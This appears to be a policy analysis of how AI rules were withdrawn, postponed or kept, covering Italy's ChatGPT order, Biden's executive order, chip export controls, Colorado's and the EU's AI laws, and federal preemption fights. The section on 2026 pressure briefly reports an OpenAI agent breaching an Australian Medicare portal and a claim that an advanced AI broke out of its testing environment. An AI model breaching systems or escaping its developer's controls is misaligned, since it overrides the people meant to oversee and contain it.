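Policy feedback is a popular explanation for why a rule's risk of repeal falls after its early years. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as programmes changing the political arena in which officials make later policy. People who gain from the rule organise to keep it, and businesses make investments that pay off only if it stays.

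Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with ones that did not. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it closed the agency that had set fares. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and soon hardly anyone had a reason to bring back regulation. The tax reform of 1986 cut rates and paid for the cuts by closing loopholes, but Congress remained free to open new ones and did so. A rule's effects can also weaken it by creating organised opponents, the subject of Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023).

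Companies sometimes defend rules that restrict them. By 2018 American power companies had spent about $18 billion to meet limits on mercury pollution, and they asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the limits. In 2020 the agency withdrew its legal justification for the limits but left them in place.

Permissions gain defenders more easily than restrictions do. The benefits of a restriction are usually spread thinly across the public, and people who avoid an accident don't know it. A permission gives companies revenue and customers a service, and both notice quickly if someone tries to take it away. New Hampshire's lottery, for example, sued when the Justice Department withdrew the Wire Act opinion it relied on. If this pattern is general, a permission that has lasted a few years should be less likely to be reversed than a restriction of the same age and form.

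However, defenders may not explain all of the fall in risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all rules have a 30 percent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 2 percent chance. The average risk is 16 percent in the first year. It falls to about 8 percent by the fifth year and about 3 percent by the eleventh, because most of the high-risk rules have ended. Each rule's risk has stayed the same, but a researcher who looked only at the averages might conclude that rules become entrenched with age.

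State referendums offer a cleaner test, because a measure that barely passed is much like one that barely failed. Among close votes in American states since 1900, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, against just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. The winning policies seem to have lasted because people stopped paying attention to the issue after the vote, and there is little sign that these policies gained supporters as they aged. If so, a rule on a quiet subject would be fairly safe even without defenders, but a rule on a subject that stays in the news might not be.

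Defenders also help less when a rule has an end date. In 2021 Congress turned the child tax credit into monthly payments to the families of about 60 million children, potentially one of the largest groups of defenders in the country. The payments stopped after six months because the law authorised them only until December, so opponents did not have to pass a law to end them.

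## AI rules withdrawn, postponed or left unenforced

AI rules are too new for anyone to estimate how long they usually last, but governments have already undone several. Observers disagree about why. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation, argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that nobody yet understands AI's long-term effects, so changing the rules as governments learn more is "a crucial feature" of regulating it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks governments are giving in to pressure. It points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

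To tell whether a reversal was a correction or a surrender, it helps to ask whether officials learned anything between adopting the rule and dropping it, and whether they replaced it with something that still dealt with the original problem.

| Rule | Instrument | Adopted | Undone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Emergency order to one company | 30 March 2023 | Suspended by 28 April 2023 | 29 days |
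| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Letter to one company | 9 April 2025 | Officials promised licences by 14 July 2025 | 96 days |
| US "diffusion rule" on chip exports | Agency rule, without the usual comment process | 13 January 2025 | Withdrawal announced 13 May 2025 | 120 days |
| FTC order against Rytr | Settlement with one company | December 2024 | Set aside 22 December 2025 | About a year |
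| Biden's executive order 14110 | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 days |
| Colorado's AI Act | Statute | 17 May 2024 | Replaced 14 May 2026 | 727 days |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Statute | In force 1 August 2024 | Postponed in 2026 | Almost two years |

The statutes lasted longest, but neither the Colorado law nor the EU duties had begun to apply when legislators changed them. The table includes only rules that officials undid, so the selection effect applies here too. It also leaves out bills that never became law, such as the California bill.

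### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a two-page emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante enforces the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and ran a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

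OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* reported that Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the Garante's decision "disproportionate" and hoped for a quick solution. He could not order a solution because the Garante is independent of the government.

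The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. Six days later it set nine conditions, which it published in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and show the notice to Italian users
- let people object to this use, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves
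- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18

OpenAI also had to propose a proper age-verification system by the end of May and run an information campaign in the Italian media. DW reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April. This rapid reversal took less than half as long as Virginia's.

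The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Garante published its conditions after heavy criticism, but the conditions are better evidence that it gave way. Its most serious objection had been that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, yet the conditions let training continue. OpenAI had to name a different legal basis for using its users' data. For data gathered elsewhere, it had to explain what it was doing and give people a way to object. The first age check relied on users to tell the truth.

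Still, Italy's reversal looks more like a correction. The Garante got changes it had asked for, kept its investigation open, and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for failing to run the information campaign. It also blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. That ban was still in place in March 2026 because the company had not engaged with the privacy rules, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante applied the same law to two similar products and let the company that cooperated return. But DeepSeek may also have been easier to keep out because it was Chinese and fewer Italians would miss it.

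The Garante reversed course without new officials or a loss in court. Criticism may have hurried the reversal, but it probably happened mainly because OpenAI was willing to meet terms the Garante could accept. An emergency order under a strong statute suits such bargaining because officials can impose it overnight and suspend it without giving up the law behind it. Italy's order is also an exception, since restrictions that shut down a service tend to last.

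In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU base in one country answers to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. In February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court held that jurisdiction depends on the date of the final decision, so the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*, 2026).

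OpenAI avoided the fine through a court ruling about divided authority. The 29-day order changed ChatGPT more than the fine did. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period when the court ruled.

### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed executive order 14110 on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies share safety test results for sufficiently powerful models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

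On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 actions to be revoked. The reasons it gives for the revocations concern diversity programmes, the border, inflation and climate policy, and none concerns AI. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and The Conference Board, a business research group, reported that the transition team thought the AI order stifled innovation.

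This is the clearest case of political turnover reversing AI policy, and the order was the weakest kind of policy instrument. The incoming officials had already decided to reverse it, so the reversal did not result from anything officials learned about its effects.

However, revoking the order did not cancel what agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump told officials to review those actions. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's memorandum on how agencies use AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the two versions. Each agency still needs a chief AI officer, a post that at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024. Agencies must still test any system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before they use it, assess its impact, and monitor it afterwards. If they exempt a system, they must now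 say so publicly. But the deadline for complying moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

Brookings finds the continuity more striking than the change, while the AI Now Institute thinks the new memoranda do little to hold anyone accountable. Both views are defensible because officials kept the internal procedures but, as Gaikwad and colleagues pointed out, removed the notice and opt-out. The procedures had support from both parties. An expert quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said much of Biden's order resembled the orders Trump signed in his first term.

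In June 2026 Trump revived the idea of testing powerful models in a weaker form. He signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Trump would have had little reason to ask for something similar seventeen months after the revocation if it had corrected a mistake.

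### The FTC and Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for turning a few words into a detailed product review. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that some customers had produced thousands of these reviews. In September 2024 it accused the company of giving people the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled without paying a fine. The order became final that December and barred the company from selling any service that writes reviews.

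The FTC had approved the Rytr order three to two along party lines. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans who voted against it, argued that a tool does not become illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. Trump made him chairman in January 2025. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to look for old orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the commission set the Rytr order aside, saying the original complaint had not met the legal standard.

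This reversal also came from turnover at the commission. An FTC settlement order binds the company, normally for twenty years, but the commission can reopen its own orders, so Rytr's lasted only as long as the commission's majority wanted it. No new facts about Rytr had emerged, but the reversal wasn't necessarily a concession to industry, because Ferguson had made the same reasonable legal argument when he had no power to act on it. The rule against fake reviews also stayed in force, so a business that posted them could still be punished.

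The FTC kept pursuing other AI cases. In February 2025, under Ferguson, it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and in 2026 it opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The new majority objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for its customers' possible fraud, but it was willing to punish a company for its own false claims.

### Two chip rules in one spring

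Export controls limit which countries can buy the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. The Commerce Department writes these rules under a 2018 law that exempts them from public notice and comment and from most court review. Officials can therefore adopt an export rule very quickly, and later officials can withdraw it almost as easily.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department issued the diffusion rule. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, blocked nearly all sales to about two dozen countries, including China and Russia, and capped sales to every other country. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, attacked the rule at once. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

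Two days before that deadline, the department said it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden companies and insult the countries in the middle group, which included Saudi Arabia. Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi state-backed company.

The reversal required new officials, since Biden's had only just written the rule. Nvidia's lobbying and the Gulf deals help explain why Trump's officials wanted it gone. They were not responding to the rule's effects, because it had none yet. They promised a replacement but did not publish one that year. The better argument for them is that they saw the problem differently. Biden's officials worried that chips sold to third countries would end up helping China, while Trump's worried that those countries would buy Chinese chips instead of American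 ones.

The second case is harder to defend as a correction. Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip so that it could legally sell it in China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement took effect immediately, and Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of stock and orders. On 14 July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences.

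The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and reversed that decision in July, although the chip and the officials in charge were the same and no court was involved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best product, which had been equally true in April. He also tied the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted China to resume selling it rare earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the chip in China, which did nothing to reduce any security risk from the sales.

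The H20 reversal came from lobbying and from bargaining with a foreign government, neither of which is among the four usual causes. The letter was weak even for an export control, since it bound only one company and officials could undo it by approving applications. Nvidia gained little from the permission, because Chinese officials then discouraged companies there from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales revenue.

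### Colorado's law that never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to assess their impact and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment by an automated system. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

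Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, according to The National Law Review. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. They passed a replacement on 9 May 2026, after two years and three legislative sessions of attempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to take effect.

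Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can get an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

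The main cause was pressure from companies. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, reports that many in the technology industry warned that the Act would drive companies out of the state. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws added federal pressure late in the process. No court struck the Act down, and political turnover was not a cause, since the same governor signed all three laws and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout.

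Some evidence also supports reading the replacement as a correction. Polis asked for revisions on the day he signed the Act, so he had doubts before the two years of lobbying that followed. The replacement keeps a good deal of protection for people who lose out, arguably more than a company's internal impact assessment would have given them. But legislators could not have learned from experience, because the Act had never applied to anyone. They had companies' predictions of its costs, which companies have an interest in overstating.

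This statute was vulnerable, even though statutes are supposed to be the strong form of regulation. Its late start gave opponents two years to organise, and it had not yet gained any defenders.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the change as an amendment, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a repeal and replacement, so a count of repeals could easily miss this case.

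### The EU moves its deadline

The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The largest set applies to high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Some of these systems are parts of products such as medical devices and lifts. The others are "stand-alone" systems, which employers, schools, banks, police forces and border agencies use to make or inform decisions about people. The duties for stand-alone systems were to begin on 2 August 2026.

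In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out any pause or grace period. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on competitiveness for the Commission, also said that the rules for high-risk systems should be delayed. On 19 November, 138 days after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed a postponement. The European Parliament and the member governments then agreed on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and August 2028 for those built into products.

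The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets out what providers must achieve, and the standards were supposed to explain how. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law; without them, each company would have had to guess how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act. Because this was a real problem that officials learned of after adopting the law, the EU is the best case, apart from Italy, for reading reversals as corrections.

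Trump administration officials objected to European technology rules, and The Regulatory Review notes that commentators saw the administration's influence in the decision. It also notes that groups such as European Digital Rights feared the EU was giving up hard-won protections. But American pressure probably mattered less than European pressure, because the postponement did little for the companies the Americans were defending. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall on OpenAI, Google and Meta among others, had begun in August 2025 and stayed in force. The postponed duties fall on a much wider range of companies, many of them European employers, banks and software makers.

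Lobbying and the missing standards both favored delay, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The late standards justified some delay, but they don't explain why the Commission denied in July that it was considering one, when it already knew they were late. Most likely, their lateness gave officials a good reason to do what companies and several governments were already asking for. No court ruling played a part. The 2024 elections had moved the Parliament to the right, which made it easier to win the votes, but Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission.

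Most of the Act stayed on schedule. The bans on uses such as scoring people by their social behaviour and inferring employees' emotions at work have applied since February 2025. Most of the transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, kept their start date of August 2026.

A postponed duty starts on its new date unless its opponents pass a law to stop it, whereas supporters of a repealed duty have to pass a new law to get it back. Postponement therefore gives a duty's supporters an advantage over repeal in the EU, where a change normally needs a proposal from the Commission and approval from both the Parliament and the member governments.

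Postponing a law gives its opponents another chance to change it, and Colorado's legislators replaced theirs less than nine months after postponing it. Rejected job applicants in Europe cannot benefit from the postponed duties until December 2027. Companies that have already paid to comply may resent competitors that waited, and are the most likely to oppose another delay. Other companies have less reason to spend the money now, because they have seen that waiting can pay off.

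## AI rules that survived or were strengthened

Colorado's legislators replaced their own AI law. Federal politicians have been trying since 2025 to override every state's AI laws, but so far they have failed. Most AI companies want a single national standard because complying with many state laws is expensive. Their critics suspect that a national standard would be weaker than the state laws.

### Attempts to override the states

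In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but it can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget. Republican senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general still opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

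The lopsided vote exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Once Blackburn had left the deal, it was going to lose, and senators who had supported it, including Cruz, voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress had used to restore drone registration in 2017, and failed again.

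On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. There was hardly any federal AI law for it to conflict with.

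The order has worked better as a threat. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia campaigned on defying the White House and won his state senate race. Federal pressure probably also helped the opponents of Colorado's law. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on the most powerful AI models about a week after the order.

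In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update reported that the administration would still let states enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights. The administration would not let them regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

Three months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a narrower version, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

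The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named two California laws that the draft would displace at least in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block that law, and a federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026. The other requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would also have "federalized" the state laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, by replacing them with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce.

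Safety groups attacked the preemption immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal proposal yet but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing a bill in July.

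In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws and require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

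None of these attempts has displaced a state law, but they have made some state legislators more cautious and led supporters of preemption to narrow their demands.

### The state laws on frontier models

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's frontier AI law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees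 who report dangers, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill in spring 2026. By October, all three states had enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute usually favours light regulation, but it called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly.

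These laws have probably lasted partly because they require fairly little. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans, so the main change is that a company can now be fined for ignoring its own plan. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The version they passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. Colorado's original law required more, and of a much wider range of businesses.

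It is too early to say that all three laws survived. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Colorado's law also looked secure until its start date approached.

### Why the pressure changed direction

In 2025, the debate in Washington was mostly about whether state AI rules would slow American companies down. By autumn 2026, it was about whether anyone could control what those companies were building, mainly because AI systems had started causing incidents that were easy to describe.

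In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for a bill she was co-sponsoring by saying that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

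Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

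On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute cited the incidents and the whistleblowers in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted the United States to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The 91 percent figure doesn't show how strong people wanted those guardrails to be, because even a weak federal standard that replaced every state law would count as one.

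Voters also worried about AI but gave it low priority. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. That was before most of the summer's incidents. After the midterms, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, though he wants to pause advanced AI and so has a reason to see a mandate in the results. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, wrote that AI was rarely the headline issue.

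The Federal Trade Commission acted without new legislation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

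A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the commission may never bring a case. But the inquiry comes from an agency run by Trump's appointees, who had dropped the order against Rytr ten months earlier. The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. That fits Trump's view, since he wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Later officials could easily drop the inquiry, as happened with the crypto lawsuits.

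Trump has not changed his mind about new legislation. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. So the summer's events changed the debate much more than the law. Illinois was the only one of the three states to pass its frontier law in 2026, and its legislature acted before the worst of the incidents became public.

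### The federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised part of their draft in late July as the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include model cards (public descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The June draft had applied its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the new bill goes by how much a company spends on AI research and development.

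The bill also narrowed the preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised this change in a statement on Capitol Releases and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

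Narrower preemption may not help the frontier laws much. The FRONTIER Act sets a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which is most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Other laws, such as California's rules on training data and watermarks, are most likely to benefit.

Separately, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have discussed a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes these terms to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. In mid-September Thune doubted that the bill would get any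 traction.

On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which takes the opposite approach to state laws. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy also wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text.

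| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Draft; sponsors introduced a revised part in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July | National standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk | Introduced, no floor vote |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Overrides state AI laws, extent unclear | No published text |
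| Anthropic's draft, October | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic rewriting that part |
| SAFE AI Act, November | States may set stronger rules | Outline only |

Whether a federal law is a floor or a ceiling matters most when federal officials lose interest in enforcing it. If it is a floor, companies still have to obey SB 53 even if a new president tells an agency to stop enforcing the federal law. If it is a ceiling, the same decision could leave nobody enforcing any rules. The June draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Its three-year limit on preemption was also a real concession, because states would have regained their powers automatically unless Congress voted to extend preemption.

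Obernolte and Trahan argue the opposite in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AI policy can last only if both parties write it, and that the framework must survive changes of Congress and administration. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order like Biden's. But any federal AI law in 2027 would come from a divided government, and Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed under divided government are less durable. Separate laws in three states are also harder to reverse than one federal law, since opponents would have to win in each state.

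### What the companies spent

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of this dispute. Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, had no rival of similar size, and neither did Uber's lobbyists when they fought the taxi companies.

Leading the Future is a group of super PACs that wants one federal framework to override stronger state rules. Its organisers copied Fairshake's structure and share a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The group raised $80.8 million, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, which also funded Fairshake, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It spent $37.6 million in 50 races.

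The Public First network backs candidates who favour stronger rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organisation, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. WYSU (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". That condition explains how Anthropic could fund opponents of preemption in February and circulate a bill with some preemption in October. Critics have suggested that the policies Anthropic wants would also help its business, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Carson, who attacked the June draft's preemption, also leads the network's Democratic super PAC, so his campaign group has some connection to Anthropic's money.

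The nonprofit Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its super PACs had reported spending $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October, more than half of it on one candidate. That total was less than two-thirds of what Leading the Future spent.

That candidate was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to Rogelberg, groups favouring regulation spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the Democratic super PAC alone had spent $15.03 million on him by December. He lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and promised to pursue the same agenda on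 AI.

Both sides therefore failed. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it targeted, but the winner held the same position, while Public First lost the race it cared about most. The result is weak evidence of whether voters support regulation, because the main candidates mostly agreed on it. Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

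Both networks did much better elsewhere. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). As with crypto, these win rates are weak evidence of influence, because the committees mostly backed incumbents.

The Florida governor's race shows that an endorsement can reveal little about a candidate's position on AI rules. Leading the Future funded a committee for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate. Public First also ran advertisements for him and cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Either at least one network misjudged him, or both wanted good relations with a likely governor.

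The money may matter more as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target them if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to know it would defend them. Public First's network spent about $1 million supporting Maloy, who later helped write the SAFE AI outline. Republicans in her state were already defending their own AI laws, so the money probably did not change her views, but it may have reduced the political risk of holding them.

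Disagreement among AI companies should help AI rules last. In the earlier cases, nearly all the companies under a restriction wanted it gone, whereas a legislator who votes for AI rules can now expect money and praise from one of the largest companies the rules cover. The disagreement may do less to protect state laws, however. Anthropic supports binding rules on frontier models, but its leaked bill suggests that it would accept fewer state laws in return.

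### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

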